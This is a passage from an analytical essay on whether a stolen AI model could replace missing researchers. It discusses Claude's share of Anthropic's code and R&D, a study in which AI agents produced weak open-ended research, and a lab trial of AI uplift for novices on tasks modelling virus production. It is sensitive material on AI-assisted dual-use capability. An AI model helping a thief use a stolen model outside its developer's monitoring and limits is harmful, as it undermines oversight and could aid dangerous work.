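These differences would shrink if the stolen model could do the work of the missing researchers. Unlike someone with a drawing of a bomb, the holder of an AI model can ask the model itself for help, such as finding a fault in the inference code, writing a training program or suggesting an experiment. The model probably can't supply its developer's unpublished methods unless they were in its training data, but it might help the holder find equally good ones.

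The most impressive evidence comes from Anthropic, which uses Claude models to help develop their successors. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its production software, up from a few percent in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

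All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was preparing to go public when it published the coding figures. But Anthropic was also urging an industry-wide pause in AI development, which suggests that attracting investors was not its only aim. Some outside evidence points to a similar trend at OpenAI. Epoch AI studied contributions to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and found that the share of working days on which contributors added code requiring very high effort rose from about 2 percent to about 8 percent in a year.

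Writing code faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration, which could be consistent with an eightfold increase in code. If coding takes 40 percent of the time on a research project and AI makes it eight times faster, coding then takes 5 percent of the project's original time. Everything else still takes 60 percent, so the project is only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would be less than 1.7 times as fast. The remaining time goes to things such as choosing experiments, waiting for chips and deciding what the results mean.

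Anthropic's experience is also a poor guide to what a thief without researchers could do, because Anthropic's experts supervise Claude's work. They choose the goals and can tell when a result looks wrong. The thief would have to rely on the model for these judgments too.

### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do research with little human help. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personality traits of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data differ from what it was designed for. The people who wrote the papers graded the results.

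Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to chips for experiments. The agents read the literature, repaired faulty computer environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

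The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the human researchers had started with, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

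The agents also had trouble using criticism. Another copy of the model repeatedly reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same faults as the human graders but listed the worst ones alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting over. An experienced researcher would probably have recognized which faults were fatal. That ability is a large part of taste, and this evidence suggests the model had too little of it to replace the researchers a thief would lack.

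Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. But newer models have since come out, and the team planned to test some of them. A model with better judgment and the same engineering skill would change the result considerably.

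The engineering alone would help some thieves a great deal. A state with plenty of chips but few engineers could use a stolen model to set up software, run experiments and fix routine faults. AI systems have also beaten human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as the time it takes to train a small model. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress in AI depends on this kind of work and how much on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving fixed measures, taste would be a smaller obstacle for a thief than their two papers suggest.

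However, the thief may not need to steal a model to get this help. Kirgis and colleagues paid for access to Claude, and a published model could do some of the same work. A stolen model might be better than these, and the thief could use it without the developer's monitoring or limits. But the developer's staff would have the same model or a newer one, so the thief might work faster without narrowing the gap.

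### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

AI research happens mostly on computers, where a model can run an experiment and get the result. A model has more difficulty helping with physical work, because somebody else has to do it and describe what happened. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI could help beginners with such work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly gave about half of them access to both AI models and the internet. The others had the internet with AI tools blocked.

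For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main test was whether they could complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The trial had so few successes that its results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted higher success rates, about 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

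The participants with AI did better on some measures. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and those with AI finished about six days sooner on average. They also got further through most of the steps in the other tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 40 percent. The range of uncertainty included no effect and some reduction in the chance of success.

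The cell-growing result is also surprising because more than half of the people without AI succeeded. Experts had expected the task to be hard without a teacher, since it depends on sterile technique and on recognizing healthy cells by sight. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. That probably would not have surprised Collins, because a video can show some of what he found that words and diagrams leave out.

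AI was less useful for assembling DNA. The models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials, and the beginners didn't know enough to notice. A trained biologist might have caught these mistakes and got more out of the same models, so absorptive capacity can matter even when the source of knowledge can answer questions.

The main reason for caution about applying the trial's results today is the age of the models. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people have had more practice using AI. On the other hand, the organizers provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one complete project. A group starting on its own would have to do all of this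 itself.
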